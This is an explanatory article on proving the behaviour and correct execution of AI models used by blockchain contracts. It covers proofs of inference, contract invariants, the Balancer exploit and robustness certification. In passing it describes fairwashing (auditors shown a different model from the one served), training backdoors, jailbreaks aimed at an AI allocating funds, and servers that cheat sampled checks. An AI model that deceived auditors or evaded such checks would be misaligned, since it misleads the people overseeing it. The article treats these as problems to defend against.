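# Provable guarantees for on-chain AI models: what can be proved about robustness, fairness and bounded behaviour

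## On-chain models and the kinds of proof applied to them

An on-chain AI model is a trained model whose output a program on a blockchain computes, checks or acts on. The model might score a borrower or forecast how far a market will swing, and the program then moves money based on that number. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender called Qiro that runs its credit-risk models on ordinary computers and posts cryptographic proofs to a blockchain, so that investors can confirm which model produced each score.

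Two kinds of proof offer guarantees about on-chain models. They share a good deal of vocabulary but establish quite different things. Cryptographers prove that a stated output came from running a stated model. Researchers in formal verification prove that a model's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in some range.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a public list of messages, called transactions, that people can add to at the end but nobody can edit. Many computers, called validators, keep copies of the list and run a protocol to agree on its order. Once they agree, every reader sees the same record, so nobody can spend the same coin twice. A valid transaction also gets onto the list eventually, even if some participants try to block it.

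A smart contract is a program stored on that list. Every validator runs it on the same transactions by the same deterministic rules, so they all arrive at the same balances. Repeating each step on every machine takes a lot of computation, so the chain charges a fee for each step, measured in a unit called gas. On Ethereum, the chain usually meant in this literature, a plain transfer of money costs 21,000 gas, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026). A contract can read only what is already on the chain, so market prices or sports results have to arrive through an oracle, a service that copies outside data onto the list. An oracle can show that a number came from a particular website, but not that the number is correct.

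These same features make mistakes hard to reverse. A bank can undo a wrong payment because it controls its own ledger, but undoing a finalised transfer on a public chain would take agreement among most of the people who run it. The contract also carries out whatever its rules imply, for whoever calls it. Some projects keep an emergency override, such as a council of key-holders who can overturn a vote, but this brings back a party that everyone has to trust. Xia and colleagues describe how a misconfigured oracle in the lending protocol Moonwell led to a loss of $1.78 million. The chain would likewise record a classifier's wrong label as permanently as a correct one.

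### What a network computes, and what a verifier proves

The learned component of a system is the part whose behaviour trained weights determine, where written rules determine the rest. In this field it is nearly always a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write this as

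$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$, the $a_i$ are the values of the units feeding into it, and $w_{ij}$ are the weights. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which returns the larger of zero and its input.

A toy network illustrates the definitions. Suppose two services report prices $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the same asset, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a lending contract adds a surcharge when they disagree. The network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and its output is the surcharge, $y = h_1 + h_2$. If $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, then $h_1 = 0.7$, $h_2 = 0$ and the surcharge is 0.7.

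Formal verification means proving that an exact mathematical statement about a system, called the specification, holds in every case it covers. Here the specification could be that the surcharge $y$ is at most 1 for all $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. A proof covers every such pair of reports, whereas a million test runs would leave almost all of them untried. A certificate is a proof that somebody else can check, and it applies to one model and one specification.

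A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. On the toy network, for example, a quick tool might bound each hidden unit separately, find that neither can exceed 1, and conclude that $y$ is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to confirm the specification, because it ignores the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never positive together. A slower tool treats $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ as separate cases, finds that $y$ equals the gap between the reports in both, and confirms the limit of 1. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units, and a network may have thousands of them, which is the main reason people accept incomplete tools.

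### Commitments and cryptographic proofs

In cryptography, a proof usually means evidence that one party, the prover, gives another, the verifier, about a computation the verifier has not repeated. It generally starts from a commitment, a published value that binds its maker to one model without revealing it. The main component is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so an owner who publishes the hash of the toy network's weights (mixed with a secret random number, to stop people guessing them) cannot later claim to have used others. A Merkle tree, built by repeatedly hashing hashes together, lets the owner reveal one value at a time. With about a million weights, some twenty hashes are enough to show that a given weight belongs to the commitment.

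A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup for models in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. A client sends an input $x$ to a service that holds secret weights $\theta$. The service returns a prediction $\hat{y}$ and a proof that $f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$, where $f_\theta$ is the network with those weights. In the toy case, the borrower learns that the committed network outputs 0.7 for reports of 0.9 and 0.2, but learns nothing else about the weights.

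Such a proof, called a proof of inference, shows that a stated output came from running a committed model on a stated input. Not every proof of inference hides the weights. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the blockchain world often attach "zk" to proofs that are merely short and quick to check. Cryptographers also give soundness and completeness their own meanings. A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and complete if an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes.

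### Running the model inside the contract

There are three ways to connect a model to a contract, and the most direct is to write the weights into the contract and run inference there. Every validator repeats the inference, so nobody needs a separate proof of it. The drawback is the fee for running the computation on-chain. Allen and colleagues call heavy machine learning inside a contract prohibitively complex and expect it to be done off-chain.

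There is no well-documented size record for on-chain models from 2025 or 2026, but Ethereum's original fee schedule gives a rough idea of how large they can be. It charges 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so each weight uses at least 8 gas every time the network runs. A network with a million weights would need 8 million gas, as much as about 380 transfers, plus the gas to fetch the weights from storage. A language model with 7 billion weights would need as much gas as 2.7 million transfers. These are rough estimates, and an implementation might pack several small weights into one operation, but packing would not save enough gas to make such a language model fit. Only small networks and simple scoring formulas fit. Their weights are also public, since everything in a contract is.

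### Running it elsewhere and checking the result

Alternatively, the model can run on ordinary hardware, and the contract checks the answer before acting on it. The parties first register a commitment to the model and put down a deposit, which the contract can confiscate from anyone caught cheating. The check can rely on a cryptographic proof, the threat of a dispute, or special hardware.

Cryptographic proofs were until recently far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) collected earlier figures of about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or a fragment of one) for a 7-billion-weight Llama model, and, for a 13-billion-weight model, 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the network. At 803 seconds per pass, a reply of 2,000 tokens would have needed about 18 days of proving. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all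 64 layers of a 32-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor, and compares the result with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that handles a model more than ten times as large. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent preprint, checks only a random sample of the work and has so far been applied only to small models.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
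|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | every generated token in a sequence of 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | no |
| FlashProve, as Solberg reports it | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | by default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token window | about 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | a random sample of the computation | 450.2 seconds | 8 MiB | by design, though part of the security argument is still open |

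Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Song reports that proving with FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as an eight-processor server takes to read in the prompt. Because the baselines differ, these ratios can't be used to rank the two systems.

These systems do not yet produce a proof that a contract can practically check. Every validator would have to download Sable's 134.8 MiB proof and spend 19 seconds of processor time checking it. Solberg plans to shrink the proof by using a second, much smaller one to prove that the check succeeded, and has built some of the parts. For now he describes the system as one for auditors of models with public weights. It would be unsafe with secret weights, because each proof reveals a little about them and about 20,000 proofs would expose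 the model. The proofs that contracts do check concern much smaller networks. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark by Modulus Labs, the company behind a trading bot with on-chain verification, in which a network of about 18 million weights took around a minute to prove. They concluded in August 2026 that frontier-scale language models were several orders of magnitude out of reach. Sable and FlashProve already make that conclusion look too pessimistic about proving time, but it still seems about right for checking proofs inside a contract.

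Sable and FlashProve both prove a statement about an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. If a server runs the original model, its proof therefore applies only to the integer version. In Sable, the two versions produce the same next word at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text.

Sampling reduces the computation needed for a proof by checking only part of the model's work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples layer by layer and includes a single run on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. In the scheme of Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to the value of every unit in the network. The client then picks an output unit at random, checks its weighted-sum equation, moves to a random unit that feeds into it, and repeats this back to the input. This cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds.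 In the experiments, the test always caught a server that had swapped in a model with very different behaviour. For a server that fabricates values to pass the test, the evidence is only that several natural attacks failed, which is weaker than a theorem. Song reports that under his default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computational work on every reply and still pass. Sampling may be enough for auditing a service that answers thousands of queries, where repeated checks eventually catch a persistent cheat, but a contract that settles one large payment has only one chance to detect cheating.

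Dispute-based checking normally needs no cryptographic proof. Someone posts a result with a deposit, and anyone who has re-run the model and got a different answer can object within a set period. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives seven days as the typical period. The result stands if nobody objects. Otherwise, both sides commit to a record of every step of their computation, and the contract compares their states at the midpoint. If the states match, the disagreement must lie in the second half; if not, it must lie in the first. Each round halves the disputed section, so twenty rounds narrow a computation of about a million steps to a single step. The contract runs that step itself and takes the loser's deposit.

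The method takes about as much computation as ordinary inference, and the model can be as large as a challenger is able to re-run. The wait for challenges rules it out for anything that must settle promptly. It also relies on at least one honest observer who has both the weights and the input, so it is poorly suited to secret models. Honest parties must get matching answers, but floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, so two honest machines can disagree in the last digits. Designers either force one fixed order, switch to integers, or, as in the TAO system that Allen and colleagues describe, accept any result within an agreed rounding error. According to the survey, Arbitrum and Optimism, the large dispute-based systems already in use on Ethereum, have not so far extended to machine learning, probably because they update a commitment to their memory after every write.

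Attested hardware adds by far the least overhead of the checks. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator and signs a statement of which program produced which output. The contract only has to verify the signature, and the result is available at once. On Nvidia's processors, this protection slows an 8-billion-weight Llama model by under 7% and a 70-billion-weight one by almost nothing, according to figures quoted by Allen and colleagues.

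The contract relies on the manufacturer's word and on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the machine. Attacks have undermined both. TEE.Fail intercepts data travelling between processor and memory, and exploits the way current server designs always encrypt equal data to equal ciphertext. An earlier flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers forge the signed statements with software alone. Chan and colleagues, who work for a company in this business, propose keeping the hardware for speed, adding a dispute period, and requiring a full cryptographic proof for a random sample of under 1% of results. They estimate from simulation that this would cost an extra $0.07 per query.

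### Letting an agent act through a contract

In the remaining arrangement, an AI agent runs on a server and submits transactions signed with its own key. The agent is typically a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. The chain neither runs the model nor checks it. The contract receives a signed transaction, which does not show whether a person, a script or a language model decided on it.

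Even the largest commercial models can therefore work this way, and the on-chain cost is that of the transactions. Setting up an account with programmable rules, such as a spending limit, adds to that cost. Xia and colleagues report 381,489 gas for a simple one under Ethereum's main standard for such accounts, about 18 times the cost of a transfer. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet makes an agent's payments automatic, but that the operator can still switch off the server. They are responding to the claim, sometimes made by promoters, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

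### Three claims that need separate proofs

Xia and colleagues observe that a rule-based trading bot can be formally verified against its specification, while a language model with 13 billion weights cannot, at least with current proof systems. If they mean proving that the model ran correctly, this is out of date, because Solberg's proof covers a model with 32 billion weights, but it still holds if they mean proving that the model does what it should. This ambiguity is common in the field, so it helps to distinguish three claims: that the contract's code is correct, that the model was executed correctly, and that the model behaves well.

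The toy network shows that proofs about the contract and the inference can both be valid while the model violates its specification. Suppose training had gone slightly wrong and the output were $y = h_1 + 5h_2$. Reports of 0.2 and 0.9 would now produce a surcharge of 3.5, which is five times what the design intended and above the specification's maximum of 1. An engineer could still prove that the contract adds exactly the surcharge it receives and never takes more than the borrower's balance, and the operator could still supply a valid proof of inference for the 3.5.

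A certificate that the surcharge never exceeds 1 also gives little assurance if the operator can run different weights after the inspection. Anchuri and colleagues mention a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves customers a biased one. A proof of inference rules out this substitution if it and the certificate refer to the same commitment, because the model that passed inspection is then the model that produced the answer. Neither can replace the other, and neither shows that the price reports the network received are accurate, which depends on the oracle.

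Allen and colleagues devote a chapter to misconceptions, including the belief that recording a model's activity on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A transaction may state that model X received input Y and returned Z, but the record alone does not show that X produced Z, since anyone could have typed it in. A proof of inference would show which model produced the answer, but would give no reason to think the answer is sound. A record of the training data does not help much either, because it does not prove that the developer used those data, and the training procedure also shapes the model's behaviour. The randomness in most training makes it infeasible to repeat the process and compare the weights. Even someone who has the weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training. The survey also notes that bias comes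 from data and training, and that moving the model onto a chain changes neither.

Cheaper proofs will not change any of this. According to the survey, a published hash is still useful because it lets people confirm that their copy of a model is authentic.

What Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing falls between proofs of execution and proofs of behaviour. It proves that a reported accuracy figure came from running the committed model on a declared set of test examples. This shows how the model behaves only on those examples, and whoever chose them has considerable influence over the result. Some newer systems go further and prove a general property, such as a fairness limit, of a model whose weights stay hidden.

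## Stating the property: why a network is harder to specify than a contract

A certificate covers one specification, so it is only as useful as that specification. Engineers have written specifications for ordinary contract code for years, and their experience shows what a proof can do and how a correct proof can miss what matters.

### What verifiers prove about contract code

Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20. The contract stores the total supply and a balance for each address, and the balances should always add up to the total supply. If a bug broke this equality, someone could hold tokens that were never issued.

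An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state. A verifier cannot try every sequence of transactions, so it proves the invariant by induction. As the training company RareSkills explains, the verifier first shows that the invariant holds immediately after deployment. It then shows, for each public function, that if the invariant held before the call, it still holds afterwards.

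Take a token with functions to transfer, mint (create) and burn (destroy) tokens. Let $B(a)$ be the balance of address $a$ before a call, $B'(a)$ its balance afterwards, and $S$ the total supply. At deployment all balances are zero and so is $S$. A transfer moves $m$ tokens from sender $s$ to recipient $t$ and changes only those two balances, so

$$\sum_a B'(a) = \sum_{a \neq s,t} B(a) + (B(s) - m) + (B(t) + m) = \sum_a B(a)$$

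and $S$ stays the same. For minting $n$ tokens, Elad, Rain and colleagues (2021), in *Summing Up Smart Transitions*, list three things to prove: the receiver's balance rises by $n$, no other balance changes, and the sum rises by exactly $n$. The function also adds $n$ to $S$, so the two sides stay equal. Burning works the same way with a minus sign. Together these steps prove the invariant for every possible history of the contract.

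The algebra is easy, but the transfer step assumes that $s$ and $t$ are different addresses, which a programmer can overlook. If someone pays themselves, and the code reads both balances before writing either, the second write replaces the first and creates $m$ tokens. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, proves the same equation for bank transfers, but its lemma does not state this condition.

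The algebra also assumes that numbers can grow without limit, but a contract's integers have a maximum and can wrap round past it. *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) uses BECToken as its example of a broken supply invariant. One of the token's functions paid several people at once, calculating the total by multiplying the number of recipients by the amount for each. With a large enough amount, the total wrapped round to zero, so the contract charged the sender nothing and credited the recipients with enormous balances.

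Automating the proof takes some extra work. The contract never stores the sum of the balances, and the number of addresses has no limit, so a standard solver has nothing to compare with the total supply. *Tracking Sums*, from the manual for Certora's commercial contract verifier, uses a variable that exists only in the proof. Whenever the contract writes a balance, the verifier adds the new value to this variable and subtracts the old one. Elad and colleagues instead built a logic that includes sums. They proved that no algorithm can decide every statement in the full logic, but existing solvers handled their benchmark problems quickly.

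A weaker invariant can be harder to prove than a stronger one. In a training example from Certora, the user tries to prove that no single balance exceeds the total supply. This is true of any correct token, but the verifier rejects it. Suppose the supply is 100 and two people hold 60 each. Neither balance exceeds 100, so this state satisfies the invariant, but a transfer of 60 from one to the other leaves one person with 120. The weak invariant allows the starting state even though no real sequence of transactions leads to it. People therefore prove the stronger invariant that all balances sum to the total supply, which rules that state out.

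### The Balancer loss

Balancer is an exchange protocol whose contracts hold pools of tokens and let people swap them at a price set by a formula. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited its second version and several copies of it. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total loss at over $125 million, of which owners reportedly recovered about $45 million.

The code rounded a number down where it should have rounded up. When a user asks to receive an exact quantity of a token, the pool multiplies that quantity by an exchange rate and then calculates what the user must pay. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, analysed a transaction in which the quantity was 17 of the token's smallest units and the rate was about 1.058. The code rounded the product, 17.99, down to 17, so the pool charged the user as if they were taking about 5.5% less than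 they were. The lost fraction would be negligible in a trade of normal size, so the attackers first pushed the pool's balances down to almost nothing, using pool tokens that they only had to settle at the end of the transaction. They then repeated the underpriced swap many times.

Certora had applied its verifier to these pools in 2022. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the company proved that users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply, which is nearly the invariant worked through above, and that nobody could mint pool tokens without a matching rise in the pool's assets. Neither property limited what a single swap could cost, so the specification was at fault and the proofs may well have been correct. This is Certora's assessment of its own work, but it fits how the attack worked, since the attackers bought real tokens for too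 little and had no need to counterfeit any.

The verifier's model of the code was also too simple. Certora had replaced the pool's mathematical functions with simplified versions, and says this can hide small rounding errors that build up. If the simplified functions did not round, the code might have passed verification even against a better specification.

With hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have caught the bug. Swapping a token for another and back should never give a profit, and no operation should reduce the value of one pool token. Each can be stated in one sentence, but proving them is harder. The full contract for Balancer's third version was still too complex for the verifier, so Certora showed the round-trip property on a simplified pool.

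Human reviewers had also come close to finding the problem. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the firm flagged the rounding behaviour in 2021 but could not tell whether it was exploitable, and recorded its severity as undetermined. The firm's 2022 review of the pools that attackers later drained excluded the mathematics library. OpenZeppelin had audited earlier pools, whose code included a comment that there would be no rounding error unless a certain function was overridden. The developers later added pools that overrode it.

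### Where a network keeps its behaviour

The program that runs a neural network is much simpler than Balancer's. The lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) show a small ReLU network in about a dozen lines of code. A bigger network runs the same loop over more numbers, and an engineer can prove that the loop does its arithmetic correctly.

That proof would establish almost nothing about how the network behaves. One line of Urban's program multiplies the first input by −0.31 and the second by 0.99, then subtracts 0.63. Nobody can say what the −0.31 is for. In a token contract, by contrast, each line has a purpose that a reader can check, such as taking a payment from the sender's balance. If a lender retrains its network, the numbers change and different people get loans, even though the code is the same.

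The natural specification for a lending model is that it predicts default correctly. Writing this as a formula would require a function that states, for every possible input, whether the borrower will repay. A developer who had that function could put it in the contract and wouldn't need the network. The function probably doesn't exist, because one borrower may repay while another with identical inputs defaults. Developers instead measure accuracy on past loans. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al., 2025) points out that such measurements are empirical and not a formal guarantee.

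Driving has the same problem. Allen and colleagues use the example of a car that should stop at stop signs, but nobody has a formula that identifies which images contain a stop sign.

Dolcetti and colleagues find the problem worse for models that generate text or images and for models that sort data into groups without labelled examples, because neither kind has a single correct label to compare the output with. An agent that trades based on news articles would be of the first kind.

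Contracts have a specification problem too. Balancer's engineers failed to write down the property they wanted, though they could have stated it in one sentence. No such sentence exists for default prediction, so people have to settle for weaker but exact properties.

### Properties that fit in a formula

A small lending model makes these properties concrete. Let $c$ be the collateral, the asset a borrower deposits and loses on default, and let $v$ be the volatility, a measure of how sharply that asset's price has been moving. Both lie between 0 and 1. The network computes

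$$s(c,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c + v - 1) + 0.15$$

and the contract lends if $s$ is at least 0. A specification then has two parts, a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the inputs satisfy it.

| Property | What the specification requires | Does the lending model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | The score always lies between −0.85 and 1.15 | Yes |
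| Monotonicity in volatility | With collateral fixed, more volatility never raises the score | Yes |
| Monotonicity in collateral | With volatility fixed, more collateral never lowers the score | No |
| Local robustness | The decision is the same for every input within 0.1 of $c=0.6$, $v=0.3$ on each coordinate | Yes |
| Stability | Changing volatility alone never moves the score by more than 2 | Yes |
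| Fairness between matched pairs | Borrowers who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same decision | Yes, because the model has no such input |

The fault in the third row is serious because the lender turns away the safer of two borrowers. At volatility 1, both ReLU terms are zero for a borrower with no collateral, who scores 0.15 and gets the loan. With full collateral, the second term is 1, so the borrower scores −0.85 and is refused.

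The formula also shows that extra collateral can lower the score once $v$ exceeds 0.5. As collateral grows with volatility fixed, the first term starts adding to the score at $c = v$, and the second starts subtracting from it at $c = 1 - v$. If $v$ is above 0.5, the subtraction starts first, so the score falls between those two points and then stays at $1.15 - 2v$. This is negative only when $v$ exceeds 0.575, so between 0.5 and 0.575 extra collateral lowers the score without changing the decision. Whoever writes the specification has to choose whether the requirement applies to the score or the decision. The decision determines whether money moves, but a requirement on the score also catches faults that would affect decisions if the lender later raised the threshold.

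A local robustness certificate for a typical borrower does not reveal this fault. Around $c=0.6$ and $v=0.3$, every input the certificate covers has volatility of at most 0.4, and the model lends to everyone in that range. The certificate is true, but the fault lies outside the region it covers. Testing on typical borrowers would miss it for the same reason.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines a global property as a statement about all inputs, or about all pairs of inputs. Monotonicity and stability are statements about pairs, so the verifier checks them by putting two copies of the model into one problem and searching for a pair that violates the property. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs, including kinds that nobody collected in advance.

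Some useful specifications are just business rules; for example, a lender might require that nobody with zero collateral gets a loan. The example model breaks this rule too, because its score at $c=0$ is 0.15 whatever the volatility. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.15 would satisfy every row of the table but approve every applicant. Properties like these rule out particular kinds of bad behaviour, but the lender still has to measure whether the model predicts well.

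### Which inputs to cover when attackers can pay for them

Most robustness research is about whether small changes to an input can alter the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest that this focus comes from computer vision, where an attacker might alter each pixel slightly. It also suits some blockchain data. If two honest price services usually agree to within 0.5%, a lender can reasonably require the model to make the same decision for every price within 0.5% of the reported one.

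A fabricated transaction history needs different treatment. Suppose a lender scores borrowers partly on how many payments their address has made. An attacker can open several addresses and send the same coins round them a hundred times, paying only the small transaction fees. This moves the count from 0 to 100, far outside any small neighbourhood, so the distance between two inputs is a poor guide to the cost of moving from one to the other.

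The lending model allows an even cheaper attack. At volatility 1, the contract refuses a borrower who offers collateral of 1. If the borrower offers 0.1 instead, the score rises to 0.05 and the contract approves the loan. This attack moves the input by nine tenths of its full range but requires less collateral, so a borrower who never meant to repay loses less by defaulting.

Chen and colleagues specify properties according to how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can set it to any value without much time, effort or money. In their detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, the only low-cost feature was the use of certain listed hash functions, because an attacker can simply rename them. One property requires that when the detector classifies a site as malicious with high confidence, say 98%,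 no change to low-cost features can make it classify the site as harmless. For features that are harder to change, they often require monotonicity. Twitter accounts with many followers are expensive to buy, so their spam account detector must never rate an account as more suspicious when its follower count rises. This means an attacker can use that feature to lower the rating only by paying for followers.

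To train a model with such guarantees, they alternate between searching for violations and repairing them. In one example, the verifier finds that a web page running one background task scores as more suspicious than the same page running three. The training program adds a constraint that forbids this and adjusts the model, and the verifier searches again. The process ends when no violation remains, or ends without a model if the constraints contradict one another. Their spam-account detector satisfied five global properties. Compared with a model that had no guarantees, its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher.

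These results are from 2021, and the models were collections of if-then rules, which are easier to verify than neural networks. The team noted that an earlier method, ART, could in principle train neural networks to satisfy global properties, but had never fully done so in its published experiments. The team's way of choosing inputs, however, can be used with any kind of model.

For a lender, the natural set to cover contains every input an attacker could reach for less than the attack would earn:

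$$A(x) = \{x' : \text{cost of changing } x \text{ into } x' < \text{gain from the changed decision}\}$$

If the model should refuse $x$, the specification requires it to refuse everything in $A(x)$. This set might include a price 20% above true value for a thinly traded token, since pushing up a small market can be affordable, but it might not for a heavily traded one. The costs are estimates that go out of date. If fees fall or the lender offers larger loans, the set grows, and the old certificate may no longer cover it. Choosing a much larger set to be safe may force the model to ignore information that helps it judge honest borrowers.

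Attackers can also plan better if they can read the weights. In a January 2024 essay on combining AI with blockchains, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that cryptographic software needs open code to be truly secure, but that openness makes an AI model much easier to attack, as The Block reports in *Vitalik Buterin eyes AI to help tackle Ethereum’s 'biggest technical risk'*. Anyone with the weights can search for a profitable input on their own computer, then use it once on the real contract. If the owner hides the weights, outsiders cannot inspect them for faults.

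According to Blockworks' *It's Vitalik's birthday today*, Buterin thought that hiding the model and its training data could overcome the problem, but warned that cryptographic methods might multiply the computation needed for some layers by 200. Even with the weights hidden, people can still submit inputs and observe the outputs. Two applications at volatility 1 would expose the lending model's fault to someone who had never seen the formula. A proved global property protects better against this, because it holds however much the attacker knows.

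Properties are even harder to state for a model that reads free text. In September 2025, Buterin predicted that if an AI allocated funding, people would put jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) and demands for all the money wherever they could (quoted in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*). An attacker can write another paragraph with almost no effort, so a guarantee would have to cover essentially every possible text. "Ignores attempts at manipulation" is also about as hard to turn into a formula as "predicts default correctly".

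### How far specification can go

Some researchers expect proofs to cover much more than properties like monotonicity. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), argue that powerful AI should provably meet requirements set by humans. They expect AI to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and search for a proof that the code meets the specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small, simple program can check one, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

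In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader framework that requires a world model and a safety specification. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the lender, the world model might describe how prices move and how often borrowers with a given amount of collateral default. The specification might say that the chance of losing more than 5% of the pool in a month must stay below one in a thousand. Unlike "predicts default correctly", that is an exact statement, which a verifier could in principle prove. Most of the difficulty is then in making the world model accurate, including its default rates.

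Andrew Dickson disputes this step in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. For example, he considers a machine that makes DNA and is guaranteed never to produce anything harmful. Proving this would require a model of what each sequence does in a human body, and nobody has one. He thinks better AI would not quickly remove the obstacle, because we lack detailed knowledge and measurements of the physical world.

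Defenders of the approach, including Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply to its critics, argue that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can be deliberately cautious, allowing for more outcomes than will really happen, and a guarantee about a narrow system can be worth having even if nobody can model the whole world. Dolcetti and colleagues also want wider use of formal methods, but they warn that researchers mostly verify a model in isolation, while a system is safe only if all its parts and their interactions are.

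The optimists' case is stronger for blockchains than for most settings, because the ledger already consists of exact rules and numbers. A proof about balances needs no theory of biology or human behaviour. Balancer shows that skilled people can still leave out the property that matters, although they can add it once they know about it. Dickson's objection applies fully to anything that reaches the contract from outside, including prices and borrowers' willingness to repay. A lender might prove that its pool stays solvent as long as no price falls by more than half in a day. If a price then falls by 60% in a day, the pool can become insolvent even though the proof is correct.

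## Certifying robustness: methods and a worked case

Local robustness covers only the inputs close to one given input, which makes it the usual first target for a verifier. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, define it for a classifier that computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it picks class $k$ for the input $x_0$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every other class $j$,

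$$f_j(x) \le f_k(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so all the coordinates may move by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

The lending model has a single score, $s(c,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c+v-1) + 0.15$, and the contract lends if the score is at least 0. Take a borrower with collateral 0.6 and volatility 0.4, who scores 0.35 and gets the loan. With a radius of 0.1, the specification is

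$$s(c,v) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } 0.5 \le c \le 0.7,\ \ 0.3 \le v \le 0.5$$

These inputs form a square. To certify the decision, a verifier computes a lower bound on the score over the whole square and checks that this bound is at least 0.

Most tools begin by searching for a counterexample, because a single one disproves the property. On a network, they use the gradient to move the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. In this square the search would end at a score of 0.15, for example at $c=0.5$, $v=0.5$. Finding no counterexample is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the property holds at the points the search did not try.

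### Interval bounds

The cheapest proof method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and highest possible value for each unit, layer by layer. The input to the first unit, $c-v$, is lowest when $c$ is smallest and $v$ is largest. The input to the second, $c+v-1$, is lowest when both are smallest. So

$$c - v \in [0.5-0.5,\ 0.7-0.3] = [0,\ 0.4]$$
$$c + v - 1 \in [0.5+0.3-1,\ 0.7+0.5-1] = [-0.2,\ 0.2]$$

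ReLU leaves the first range alone and cuts the second to $[0, 0.2]$. The score is lowest when the first unit is as small as possible and the second as large as possible:

$$s \ge 0 - 0.2 + 0.15 = -0.05$$

This is below 0, so the method gives no certificate, but that doesn't show that the model is not robust. The first unit reaches 0 only when collateral is 0.5, and the second reaches 0.2 only when collateral is 0.7. No borrower has both collateral values, but interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each unit and ignores the fact that they share the same inputs.

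The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. It succeeds on this borrower for any radius up to 0.0875. In deeper networks, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the bounds often become useless after a few layers unless the network was trained with this method in mind.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, an algorithm that many leading verifiers build on, keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each unit with a formula in terms of those inputs. It turns the formula into a number only at the end.

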